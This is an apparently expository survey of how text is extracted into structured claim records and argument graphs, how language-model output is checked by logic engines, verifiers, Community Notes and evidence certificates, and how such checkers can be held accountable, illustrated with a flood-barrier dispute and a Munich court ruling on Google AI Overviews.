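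Given a correct record of the engineers' conversation, the program was right in all 12 decisions about which explanations a withdrawn observation would affect. When GPT-4o extracted the record, it found only three of the seven links, and the program answered just one of three such queries correctly. The three links were right, so the failures came from the missing ones. A reader wouldn't notice these omissions, because a missing link looks the same as a statement that doesn't depend on the withdrawn premise. Newer models may find more of the links.

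### Valid proofs from wrong premises

A logic is sound if true premises can never lead to a false conclusion. Soundness is an advantage over a language model's free reasoning, which can go wrong at any step. But false premises can still lead to false conclusions in a sound logic, and in many of these systems a language model supplies some of the premises.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, make this division of labour explicit. Their logic engine does all the reasoning, and whenever it needs to know whether a simple statement is true, it asks a language model. The model has to answer two separate questions: whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. There are four main outcomes:

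| | Can refute it | Cannot refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify it** | Contradictory | True |
| **Cannot verify it** | False | Unknown |

In one example, the model was asked whether the discovery of America took place in 1492. It could neither verify nor refute the claim because people disagree about who discovered America, which a single true-or-false question would have hidden.

In an ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If the model both verified and refuted the barrier claim, an engine using such a logic could prove any unrelated claim. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make unrelated conclusions provable.

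In tests on short factual statements, asking both questions raised a standard accuracy measure by about six percentage points over asking one. The system gave a verdict on only about half the statements, so part of the gain may come from skipping difficult ones. Allen and colleagues argue that declining to answer is better than guessing, which is fair when a reader can look for the answer elsewhere.

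In a larger demonstration, valid reasoning produced dangerous conclusions. The researchers gave the engine 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. Some of the inferred statements were plainly wrong, including that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. By comparing the inferences with the language model's answers, the system found 92 contradictions that pointed to medically significant errors. The model's answers thus helped to correct mistakes in the rules written in logic.

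In a letter to the journal's editors, Allen and colleagues explain that the wording of the questions put to the model affects accuracy but not soundness, which depends only on the logical structure. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the model answered every question wrongly. If the model's training data repeated the agency's 40 per cent figure many times but never included the insurer's objection, the model may readily verify the barrier claim. The engine can then combine that claim with a rule about similar valleys and prove that a second barrier would work.

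The engine stores the model's answers to keep them the same within a session, but the researchers accept that the answers may differ between sessions. Two readers could therefore check the same sentence on different days and get opposite verdicts, each with a valid proof.

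## What is kept and what is lost when text becomes a structured record

A logic engine can reason only about the claims that reach it. If extraction drops the words "in two dry years", no later step can bring them back. The systems described so far differ in how much of a text they have a place for:

| System | Claim | Actor | Source passage | Qualifier | Warrant | Objection | Tone or framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
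| Nanoarguments | As a sentence | Yes | Optional | Yes | Only as a separate claim | Yes | Only in quoted words |
| Wikidata | As a property and value | Rarely | Link to a page | Yes | No | On a discussion page | No |
| PaperTrail | As a sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only in the passage |
| GroundWork | As a sentence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the passage |
| ArgLLMs | As a sentence | No | No | Only as a counter-argument | No | Yes | No |
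| ArgRAG | As a sentence | No | Yes | Only in the passage | No | Yes | Only in the passage |
| ABDA-NL | As a formal statement | No | Outside the reasoning | As a condition or exception | As a rule | Yes | No |

"Yes" means the system has a place for the item, whether or not anyone has filled it. The row for ArgLLMs describes the basic version, in which the model writes all the arguments.

GroundWork covers more parts of an argument than the other systems. The systems that compute a verdict tend to keep little of the original wording, except for ArgRAG, which hardly breaks the text up. None of the systems records tone separately.

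### Mistakes in the extracted graph

Developers often ask a second language model to check the graph that the first one extracted. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested how well this works in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They copied the argument graphs that people had made for 112 short texts and damaged each copy by removing a required field, giving two items the same identifier, pointing a link at an item that did not exist, or making statements support each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed every damaged and undamaged graph three times.

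Gemini found almost all the damage, including 97 per cent of the circles. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2 per cent of them it gave different answers to identical requests. An ordinary program finds all four faults every time and takes about a millisecond, while Gemini takes nearly three seconds.

Gemini's false alarms were more common in graphs that contained an exception (13.8 per cent) than in those that did not (5.6 per cent). It sometimes mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. The insurer's upstream comparison is a blocking statement, so a model reviewer could be least reliable about the objections that matter most in a dispute over an inference.

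These tests covered only the form of the graphs. If extraction linked the insurer's objection to the claim instead of the warrant, the graph would still be well formed and the program would accept it. Bąba and Chudziak want programs to do every check that has an exact answer. They would leave language models, and ultimately people, to judge whether a graph fits its text, but they did not measure how well either does this.

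Other studies compare extracted graphs with ones that people made. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to mark the claims and premises in student essays, and it found their exact boundaries with an F1 score of 0.87. On a different collection of short texts, it labelled pairs of statements as supporting, attacking or unrelated with an F1 score of 0.81. The two scores are not directly comparable, but a link in the graph is correct only if the model gets both tasks right.

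Long discussions are harder. Clayton, Damonte and Gaizauskas (2024), in *Parsing Graphical Summaries from Argumentative Dialogues*, introduced argument summary graphs, in which each item summarises one comment and supports or attacks another comment or the main topic. They built 590 example discussions from a website of edited debates and compared two methods. In the pipeline, one model summarises each comment, another judges every pair of comments separately, and an algorithm assembles the most probable tree. The alternative is a single model that reads the whole discussion and writes out the graph. These are the results for Llama 2:

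| | One level, pipeline | One level, single model | Two levels, pipeline | Two levels, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side of the debate (F1) | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Corrections needed to the structure | 0 | 0.2 | 8.25 | 1.45 |

A correction means adding or removing an item or a link. With one level, the pipeline needed no corrections only because the researchers had told it that every comment attached to the topic. With two levels, it needed more corrections than the 3.8 needed by a crude rule that attached every comment to the topic.

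Clayton and colleagues suggest that errors build up along the pipeline, and that a model which sees only two comments cannot tell that a third would fit better. Anyone designing a record that people can contest therefore has to choose between a pipeline, which gives readers a separate judgement on each pair to check, and a single model, which produces the whole graph at once but makes far fewer mistakes.

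Adding a second level made the single model worse too, and real discussions go much deeper. In *Graphical Summarisation of Argumentative Text*, Clayton (2026) built a second collection from readers' comments on the *Guardian* website, where the graphs averaged 5.7 levels. A newer model, Llama 3, scored an F1 of 0.92 at placing comments in the edited debates but only 0.50 on the readers' comments. The second figure comes from six discussions, and the model's input did not show which comment replied to which, information a real website would have. Both models are several generations old.

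The discussions themselves may be part of the difficulty. When two people labelled 282 pairs of comments from this collection, they agreed on 204. In 64 of the 78 disagreements, one of them saw support or an attack where the other saw no argumentative link. A graph that stores only one person's labels leaves out such disagreements, and a model whose labels differ from that person's isn't always wrong.

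### Claims cut from their context

A claim can change meaning outside its paragraph, even when it is copied correctly. Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense alone and still means what it meant in the original. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith defends government regulation. An extractor might produce "John Smith supports government regulations". This is clear on its own, but a fact-checker who found Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare could mark it false, even though the original sentence was true.

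They therefore judge a claim by whether missing context would change the verdict on it. For each claim, GPT-4o writes the fullest version that the surrounding text allows. The system searches the web separately for the short and the full version, and GPT-4o decides whether the results support each one. Here is what happened to claims extracted by their own method, Claimify, from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, using Google search:

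| Effect of adding context | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| There was nothing to add | 16.3% |
| The verdict stayed the same | 58.4% |
| The verdict stayed the same, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one | 7.9% |
| The search for the full claim missed evidence that the short claim had found | 5.8% |
| The verdict changed | 11.5% |

Three other extraction methods gave similar results. Across all four methods and two search engines, the verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5 per cent of claims. Most steps, including the judging, used GPT-4o, so the exact figures may differ with another model.

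The third row describes claims that pass for the wrong reason. If a text calls Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy, a page about a John Miller who designs buildings might seem to support the extracted claim "Miller has been described as an architect". The fourth row shows that adding context has drawbacks too. A longer claim can be harder to match with evidence, and it gives people more details to dispute at once, which defeats the purpose of splitting the text.

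Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, and that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". The right size for a claim depends on the text. In consumer advice, *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical statements, splits a list of a drug's side effects into one claim per effect. In descriptions of clinical cases, it keeps a chain of causes together, because separate claims would no longer show what led to what.

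It is hard to tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. *TriQua* (2026) stores qualifiers alongside each fact, and it checks for missing context by having a model look for words that point outside the fact, such as "she", "the study" or "next year". "John Smith supports government regulations" contains no such words. The agency's claim wouldn't either, if somebody left out the two dry years and replaced "the barrier" with its name.

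Some extractors remove context on purpose. *BioDivergence* (2026) describes a program that extracted 527,907 claims from biomedical abstracts by keeping sentences that report findings and filtering out background and methods. It filters out, for example, a sentence saying that the researchers looked back over 120 patient records, a detail readers need to judge how strong the finding is. A program like this could easily classify the sentence about the dry years in the agency's report as background and remove it.

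Conditions are also easy to lose. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), on extracting statements from conversations, notes that a condition such as "after I move" can be essential to a statement's meaning. Without it, a customer's promise to buy flood insurance after moving could read as a promise to buy it now.

Ambiguous sentences can disappear from the record. Claimify drops a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, even if part of it is clear. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise tell a model to return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of a claim. This is better than guessing, but the reader of the record needs to see that the sentence existed. Otherwise, a vague promise by the agency would leave nothing in the record to object to.

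Claimify puts square brackets around words it inferred from the surrounding text, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader can then accept that John called for peace and still dispute the words the model added.

### True statements that mislead together

A true statement can mislead. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who has never played chess but boasts "I have never lost a game of chess". A text can also mislead through the order of its statements, even if each one is true and complete. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie from such texts in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*.

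Researchers started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model rewrote them as fluent text in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. In the altered version, she goes out with John first, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

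The researchers then measured how well different checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the misleading ones. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Checker | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each fact separately | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text at once | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, then the order of events | 65.3 |

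FactScore did no better than chance, although it used the same model as the whole-text check. A stronger model would probably not help FactScore much, because it never compares one fact with another, but the whole-text check might well improve with current models.

DoveScore is the researchers' own attempt at a solution. It separates events from descriptions, whose order doesn't matter, and combines three checks:

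```
order score  =  1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events)

DoveScore    =  e × (share of events that are correct) × (order score)
                + (1 − e) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

e            =  share of all facts that are events
```

In the assembly's debate, the insurer raised its objection, the auditor presented costings for moving homes, and then the members voted to fund the barrier. A summary that puts the vote first suggests that the members did not know about the problems when they voted. The summary describes each event correctly, so it gets full marks on a claim-by-claim check. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so the order score and the DoveScore are both 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

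DoveScore beat the whole-text check by only one point, and it did slightly worse than the best existing checker on the most subtly altered texts. GPT-4o mini also wrote the misleading texts in English, based on fiction, so real propaganda may be easier or harder to detect.

The larger limitation is that a summary can mislead even when its events are in the right order. Both statements in "The new flood barrier opened. In the next two years, losses fell by 40 per cent" are true, but many readers will conclude that the barrier caused the fall. A record that lists the two statements separately does not fix this, because it has no item for the causal claim they imply together. If somebody adds that claim to an argument graph, the insurer can object to it, but an extractor that records only what the text states will not add it.

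### Knowledge that resists the form

Some losses would remain even with perfect extraction. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall made the best-known case against formal structure in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), drawing on experience with systems for recording arguments, designs and shared work. They observed that people often avoided the systems' formal features or used them in ways the designers had not intended, and gave four main reasons.

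The first is the effort of dividing and labelling one's thoughts, which also slowed users of IBIS and gIBIS. Much knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it. An experienced river engineer may distrust the upstream loss figures because they don't fit what she has seen of the river, but be unable to write down a warrant that the agency could examine.

Structure can also force people to commit too early. An analyst who has read only the agency's report might enter the dry years as a qualifier. After reading the insurer's statement, she might see them as a rival explanation for the fall in losses. If she has already built a graph around her first choice, she may keep that choice because changing the graph is too much work. People doing different tasks also need different structures. An engineer might organise the same documents by stretch of river, and a lawyer by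 who knew what and when.

Language models reduce the effort but may make people commit to a structure even earlier, because a model assigns every label before the user has read anything. The data analyst who saw a demonstration of GroundWork feared losing control for a similar reason. Shipman and Marshall recommended letting people start with informal notes and add structure gradually, with suggestions from the computer. Nanoarguments partly allows this because an author can publish a plain "statement" without deciding whether it is evidence or a hypothesis.

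Another reason concepts are difficult to record is that a disputed term can occur in nearly every claim. The agency may count damage to buildings as flood losses, while a farmer also counts a ruined season. To record this disagreement, someone would have to define "flood losses" in a separate item and link every figure to it.

Extractors often discard stories. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs a model to extract only what affects whether a statement is true and to leave out "narrative colour". *DecMetrics* (2025) treats examples and hypothetical cases as unverifiable. Both choices make sense for translating text into logic or scoring its accuracy. But if a resident describes carrying her father upstairs because the flood warning came an hour late, an extractor would probably keep only "The warning came an hour late" and drop the part that shows what the delay meant to people.

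### The case for losing something

Structured records are useful because they leave things out. A record that kept every word, with its order, tone and context, would be the original text. A reader can find an insurer's objection in seconds only because somebody has separated it from the rest of the insurer's statement. Two people can also compare their objections more easily once both have reduced them to the same few parts.

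Losing the tone can even make a dispute fairer. A confident, well-written report may persuade readers who would doubt its main claim if they saw it next to the dry years. And the insurer's upstream comparison is just as strong if the insurer expressed it rudely.

What a record should leave out depends on its purpose. The resident's story is a distraction if the insurer wants to challenge the 40 per cent figure, but it may be the best evidence available to an inquiry into why people ignored the warnings. A single record made in advance for every purpose will therefore always leave out something a later reader needs.

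### Keeping the source passage

Attaching the original passage to each item lets a reader recover what extraction removed. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), on reusing evidence from fact-checking articles, compares copied sentences with rewritten ones. A copied sentence keeps the author's words but may contain a "he" or "this" that is unclear out of context. A rewritten sentence is easier to reuse, but the reader has to trust the rewriting, so a record can store both versions.

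A quoted passage must be an exact copy for an ordinary program to confirm that it occurs in the source, which is one of the checks that Bąba and Chudziak recommend. The instructions in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) require a model to copy one unbroken stretch of text, including the punctuation, and to return nothing if no passage fits. But they also allow the model to trim a rhetorical opening, so even an exact quotation can lose some of the original's tone.

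A passage helps most when the missing words were close to the claim in the source. If the agency's report mentions the dry years only in an appendix, the passage will not contain them unless the extractor specifically included them. Storing more text around each claim would catch more of these cases, but readers would have more to search through.

Some things have no source passage for the record to link to. The agency never wrote down its warrant, and the engineer never put her doubts about the figures into words. A summary can also present events in a misleading order even when every claim matches its passage, so checking the claims one by one won't reveal the problem. If extraction missed the insurer's objection, nothing in the record leads a reader back to the insurer's statement.

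## Who answers for the layer that checks the model

Somebody chooses the program that extracts the claims, the documents it reads and the rules that turn them into a verdict. A layer built to check a language model could therefore become a judge that nobody can challenge. We can set out this worry as an argument:

1. Every checker needs somebody to choose its claims, its sources and how much each one counts.
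2. These choices largely settle the result.
3. Scores, graphs and proofs make the result look neutral.
4. A checker's rulings therefore reflect its makers' choices, but people accept them as if nobody had chosen anything.

### How much the choices settle

Every design requires someone to decide how much each source should count. ArgRAG gives every passage a starting strength of 0.5 so that nobody has to rate it, but this still means deciding that a news article repeating an agency's figure should start with the same strength as the report the figure came from. Making such choices is not a fault in itself, since courts also have to decide which evidence to admit.

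How much the choices determine the result depends on the question. In the trust-weighted logic checker, refusing unsigned statements changed the barrier claim from "indeterminate" to "verified" without any new evidence. When Cunningham and colleagues changed the starting score of parliamentary speeches, their overall results stayed the same. No choice of weights affects whether the words "40 per cent" occur in the agency's report. The worry is most justified in disputes over causes and the weight of evidence, where readers may most want a verdict. An operator could measure the problem by running the checker with several reasonable settings and publishing how often the verdict changes.

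There is less evidence that people see formal presentation as neutral. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) describes a study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation in which many participants worried about political bias in traditional news but saw chatbots as neutral, even though the chatbots made factual errors. The study was small, and chatbots are not formal checkers. In experiments with more formal displays, PaperTrail's cards lowered trust in the model, and coloured marks of certainty lowered trust in Google's overviews. But people who trust a summary less may still trust the tool that warned them about it, and neither experiment measured trust in the tool.

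Researchers' descriptions of these systems give some reason for concern. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, present symbolic components as auditors that can turn a model's "black box" into a "glass box". They define verification as proving that a system follows a specified rule, which leaves open who specified the rule and whether it is a good one. They also warn of "audit washing", in which organisations confirm that policies exist instead of examining how a system reasons. A company could do something similar with a formal checker by advertising that every answer had passed its logical checks without mentioning that the company wrote the rules.

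The argument shows that a checker judges, but not that its judgments have to be beyond challenge. Courts judge too, and they publish their reasons and allow appeals. Four kinds of proposal are meant to keep a checker's judgments open to challenge.

### Leaving trust to each reader

One approach is to have no central judge. A shared public record would store claims and the connections between them, and each reader's own software would decide whom to believe. This kind of design, sometimes called an epistemic stack, has several layers:

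| Layer | What it contains | Example from the barrier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and identity | Data and documents, and who produced them | The loss figures, with the agency's signature |
| Inference | How someone reached a claim from the evidence | A link from the loss figures to the 40 per cent claim |
| Discourse | Replies, counter-arguments and alternatives | The insurer's upstream comparison |
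| Assessment | How far to believe each claim | Different for each reader |

Only the last layer, the application, weights claims by trust, and it does so when a reader asks a question. Two readers could draw on the same record through different applications, one that discounts what agencies claim about their own projects and another that favours peer-reviewed hydrology.

The best argument for this design is that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on the state of the debate. For example, the agency and the insurer could both accept that the insurer has raised the upstream comparison and that the agency has not answered it. If contributors can only add entries, an attempt to discredit the insurer becomes one more entry that others can answer. Nanopublications already provide something close to the lower layers.

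The main objection is that this system could still be captured, just at a different point. A rich organisation could pay for thousands of entries, or fund the most popular application and choose its default settings. Showing each contributor's stake in the dispute would expose some of this influence, but would not stop the organisation from producing more entries than everyone else. The record would also be far too large to read, so a program would have to select and summarise entries, and its designers' judgement would again affect what readers see. Readers could also choose applications that hide whatever they dislike.

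Another objection is that much knowledge does not consist of positions that are true or false. Suppose a hydrologist teaches residents to think of flood losses as the product of how often the river floods and how much people have built beside it. This concept helps them understand the whole dispute, but a record designed around claims and objections has no obvious place for it. Contributors might work on positions they can defend and neglect explanations like hers.

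### Reliability scores along a chain of citations

A public system could calculate trust by a method that anyone can inspect, instead of leaving it to each reader. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) calls one version of this "provenance tracing". A program would split documents into claims and label each claim as new or cited, and as fact or opinion. It would then follow citations back to the original data and estimate any unstated connections.

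The program would then score each link's reliability, based partly on the quality of the sources. It would look for sources that cite one another in a circle and adjust for known conflicts of interest. A public database would keep successive versions of these assessments and let people endorse or object to individual links.

This could correct some of the faults in earlier systems. If five news articles all led back to the agency's report, tracing could show that they amount to one source, whereas ArgRAG may count them as five. Forethought also proposes tracking how reliable people and organisations have been on particular topics, whereas the trust-weighted checker applies the same reputation to all of a source's claims. AI answers without sources would receive little trust, so developers would have a reason to make their systems' answers easier to trace.

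However, the scores need a formula, and Forethought does not specify one. Consider a chain from a newspaper article back to the loss figures:

| Link | Score |
|---|---|
| The article matches the agency's press release | 0.9 |
| The press release matches the agency's report | 0.8 |
| The report's claim follows from its loss figures | 0.6 |

Multiplying the scores gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, while taking the weakest link gives 0.6. If scores above 0.5 count as reliable, the claim passes only under the weakest-link rule. Publishing the formula lets the insurer see this, but does not show which formula is better. The insurer also needs to know why the last link scored 0.6, because that is the inference it disputes.

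Forethought acknowledges that citations are largely objective but credibility is partly subjective. It also warns that errors could accumulate when language models work on one another's output. If a model gets each link right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five links in a chain right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). The full system would involve many design choices and be most useful at a large scale, so its builders would get little early feedback on those choices.

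People with poor ratings would have reason to attack the system, sue its operators or set up a rival. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust or labelling the subject as controversial. Both are sensible, but adopting either means accepting that an open calculation cannot settle such disputes for everyone.

### Notes that people with opposing views find helpful

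Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users decide what context to add to posts. Contributors write notes, and other contributors rate them. A note appears to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X has published the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation that determines which notes appear.

The core of the published method predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

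```
predicted rating  =  m + g + h + (v × w)

m   the average rating
g   how generous this person's ratings are in general
h   how helpful the note is, apart from viewpoint
v   the person's position on a scale of viewpoints
w   the note's position on the same scale
```

Without being told which side anyone is on, the program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. People who rate many notes alike therefore end up with similar positions. If a note is popular only on one side, v × w accounts for most of its popularity and h stays low. In the original version, a note normally needed an h of at least 0.40 to appear. X has since added more models and safeguards.

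Suppose residents of the valley rate two notes on the barrier sentence, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. People upstream have a position of −1 and people downstream have +1. To keep the example simple, m + g is 0.4 for everyone:

| Note | Average rating upstream | Average rating downstream | h | w | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years were dry | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.05 | Yes |
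| Losses fell as much upstream | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | No |

For the second note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.9 for upstream raters and 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.1 for downstream raters. If nine out of ten raters lived upstream, 82 per cent of all ratings would be favourable, but in this simplified version h would still be 0.10 and the note would stay hidden.

The method's greatest strength is that a group cannot win by size alone. If the agency's supporters all rated the same way, they would mostly change a note's position on the scale, not its h. No employee has to decide which side is right, and readers may accept a correction more readily if people on their own side approved it.

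But agreement between opposing groups is not the same as truth. The hidden note contains the insurer's objection, which removes all the credit given to the barrier, while the visible note only limits the claim. If people downstream reject the upstream comparison because they want their barrier to succeed, their reluctance still counts towards hiding the note. The method works best for mistakes that both sides can recognise. It also gives a hydrologist's rating no extra weight for her expertise.

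According to Forethought, the first notes written by bots appeared on X in the months before December 2025. Human raters still decide whether X shows these notes. Bots can write them quickly, and a correction helps most before a false post has spread. Forethought estimates very roughly that assessing a post and drafting a note costs between one and ten US cents, which is little for a post with thousands of readers.

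The same sketch extends the idea to the whole web and proposes that a model predict which notes a broad majority will find helpful. Notes could then appear before enough people had rated them, and the real ratings would later be used to check the predictions. This would be faster than having people choose among notes written by bots, but the model's guess about people's opinions would determine what early readers see. A bot trained to win approval might also learn to write about the dry years and avoid the upstream comparison.

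### Evidence that a simpler checker can verify

A second language model may share the first one's mistakes, so its agreement is weak evidence. Developers could instead ask for evidence that something simpler can check. For example, an ordinary program can confirm that a cited document exists. Bąba and Chudziak recommend this division of labour for argument graphs, and developers could extend it to whole answers.

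Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, turn this idea into a framework called TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), which rests on four principles. With each answer, a system must supply evidence that people or outside tools can check without trusting the model. Checking the evidence should be much easier than producing it. Dissatisfied users can ask for stronger evidence. The right kind of evidence depends on the field and the user. For example, mathematics may require a formal proof, while law requires arguments that people can defend.

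In their first example, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether N = 474,397,531 is a prime number. The direct method is to try dividing N by every number up to about 21,781. The model instead produced a Pratt certificate, a short proof that consists of the number a = 46,305,020 and these facts:

```
N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

a^(N−1)        leaves remainder 1 when divided by N
a^((N−1)/p)    leaves a remainder other than 1,
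               for p = 2, 3, 5 and 251
```

These facts mean that the powers of a go through N − 1 different remainders before they repeat. Each remainder must share no factor with N. There are only N − 1 numbers from 1 to N − 1, so none of them shares a factor with N, and N is prime. A sceptic needs to check only the factorisation and five remainders. The model also wrote the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so the result no longer depends on the model's reliability.

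The legal example offers much weaker guarantees. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, the US Supreme Court considered whether a woman who tested hotels' compliance with disability law could sue over a hotel's reservation website when she never intended to stay there. The model turned 164 pages of legal briefs into a graph of 40 arguments, linked by 52 attacks and 40 supports. It then wrote a program to check that every link connected two arguments in the graph. That check doesn't show whether the model interpreted the briefs correctly, and the model's output included a caveat that legal accuracy needed an expert.

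The program is also faulty. It prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing the order of any briefs. Its list of dates puts a brief by Laufer's supporters before her own, although they filed theirs a week later. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it, but a user who only ran the program would see a tick and not learn that the order was never checked.

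The model's output also included the suggestion that the case was close because 19 arguments favoured the hotel and 21 favoured Laufer. These numbers only count the arguments the model had extracted from each side's briefs. If it had split one long argument into three, the balance would have been different even though the law was the same.

The main objection to relying on such evidence is that it works best where there is least to dispute. A program could confirm that the agency's figure is in its report, but not that the barrier caused the fall in losses. Someone also has to decide what evidence is enough. In TAIR's proposed workflow, language models suggest forms of evidence, choose the most promising one and score the results before the user sees them. The user can reject the result or run outside tools, but only after the models have chosen what to present. Bowers and Ludäscher have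 yet to build and evaluate the full workflow.

The approach still helps because it reduces the number of questions that need judgement. A checker should list the tests a claim passed and mark everything else as unresolved, so that readers don't mistake "the quotation is genuine" for "the claim is true".

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose argument graphs that people can edit, like those of ArgRAG. They warn that without proper governance, a system could produce arguments that sound right but violate a field's requirements. Its designers also still have to decide who can start a dispute, how to resolve disagreements and when to stop. No formula can settle these questions, but courts have established ways of doing so.

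### What a person named in a summary can demand

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews included claims that a Munich publisher used dubious business practices. These appeared when someone searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and linked the publisher and one of its companies to unrelated firms and subscription traps. On 2 February, their lawyers complained by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

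The publishers went to court, and on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is an interim injunction, so the court ruled on provisional evidence without a full trial.

The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements rather than search results. The overviews answered the question with their own wording and structure, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms. The source listed first was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

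Google argued that users could check the overviews by following the links. The court replied that a statement's author generally remains liable even if further research could prove it false. It compared the overviews to newspaper front pages, which people read without turning to the article inside. It added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The court required Google to show that damaging factual claims were probably true. Reviews by unknown customers were not enough, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the linked websites for a statement those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, some people would have no effective protection. Google had since changed the overviews, but the court still saw a risk of repetition, partly because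 Google had not made a binding promise to stop.

A reader who believed the overviews could not have brought this case. The publishers could sue because the overviews named them and damaged their reputation. The insurer has no similar claim over the omission of its objection, because the barrier sentence does not name it. If a summary falsely said that the insurer had invented the upstream figures, the insurer could ask a court to stop that statement, and under the Munich court's reasoning the company behind the summary would have to support the accusation.

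The remedy is also narrow. An injunction can remove a false statement, but it does not restore missing context, attach the objection to the summary or inform people who have already read it. The court noted that the EU's AI Act leaves people's existing legal rights in place and adds only the option of complaining to a market regulator.

The law is not settled either. Google announced in June that it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) reports that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June, though in a different context. The court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German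 ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", though only a small minority of chatbot users regularly do.

### Five conditions for an answerable checker

Readers need protection that does not depend on a summary having named them. The proposals and the Munich case together suggest five conditions that a checker should meet, each of which an outsider can test:

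| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The operator publishes the rules | Rerun a sample of verdicts and see whether the results match |
| The operator logs every change | Pick an old verdict and find the rules and sources that produced it |
| Someone independent measures the error rates | Have qualified people check a random sample of verdicts without seeing the checker's results |
| Nobody can silently delete an objection | Submit objections and look for them months later, or for a record of who removed them and why |
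| People can appeal to someone outside the system | Follow a sample of appeals and see whether the successful ones changed the verdict |

The published rules have to include the list of sources, the weights, the thresholds and any instructions to a language model. The operator also has to store any model answers used to reach a verdict, or outsiders could not reproduce that verdict. Publishing the rules would let the insurer discover that it lost because the checker excludes unsigned statements, and argue against that rule, though this would not prove the rules fair.

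A log should record each change and its effects. If an operator lowers the threshold for "reliable" from 0.5 to 0.4, the barrier claim, which scores 0.43, becomes "reliable". The agency and the insurer should both be able to see that the label changed because of the new threshold, not because of new evidence.

A checker can have a low overall error rate even when many of its warnings are wrong. Suppose it examines 1,000 claims, of which 100 lack support. It catches 80 of these but also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound claims. Its overall error rate is (20 + 45) / 1,000 = 6.5 per cent, but 45 of its 125 warnings, or 36 per cent, are wrong. The operator should therefore report missed errors and false warnings separately, and break both down by type of dispute, because a checker may handle quotations well but objections to an inference badly.

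The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find 10 mistakes in a random sample of 200 verdicts, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 9 per cent. Reviewers will also disagree about some verdicts, and the operator should publish how often they do.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to remove an objection, for example if it is spam or reveals private information. They can still leave a public note with the date, the reason and the name of whoever made the decision. A tester should also check whether an ordinary reader of the claim can find the objections that remain, since few readers will see one on the fortieth page of replies.

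An appeal needs someone who does not work for the operator and whose decisions the operator must follow. GroundWork's rule that a person must accept each of the model's proposals does not provide this, because that person also controls the argument and may be the one who is wrong. Google's online form did not provide it either. The publishers got an independent ruling only by going to court, which is too slow and expensive for most disputes over a summary.

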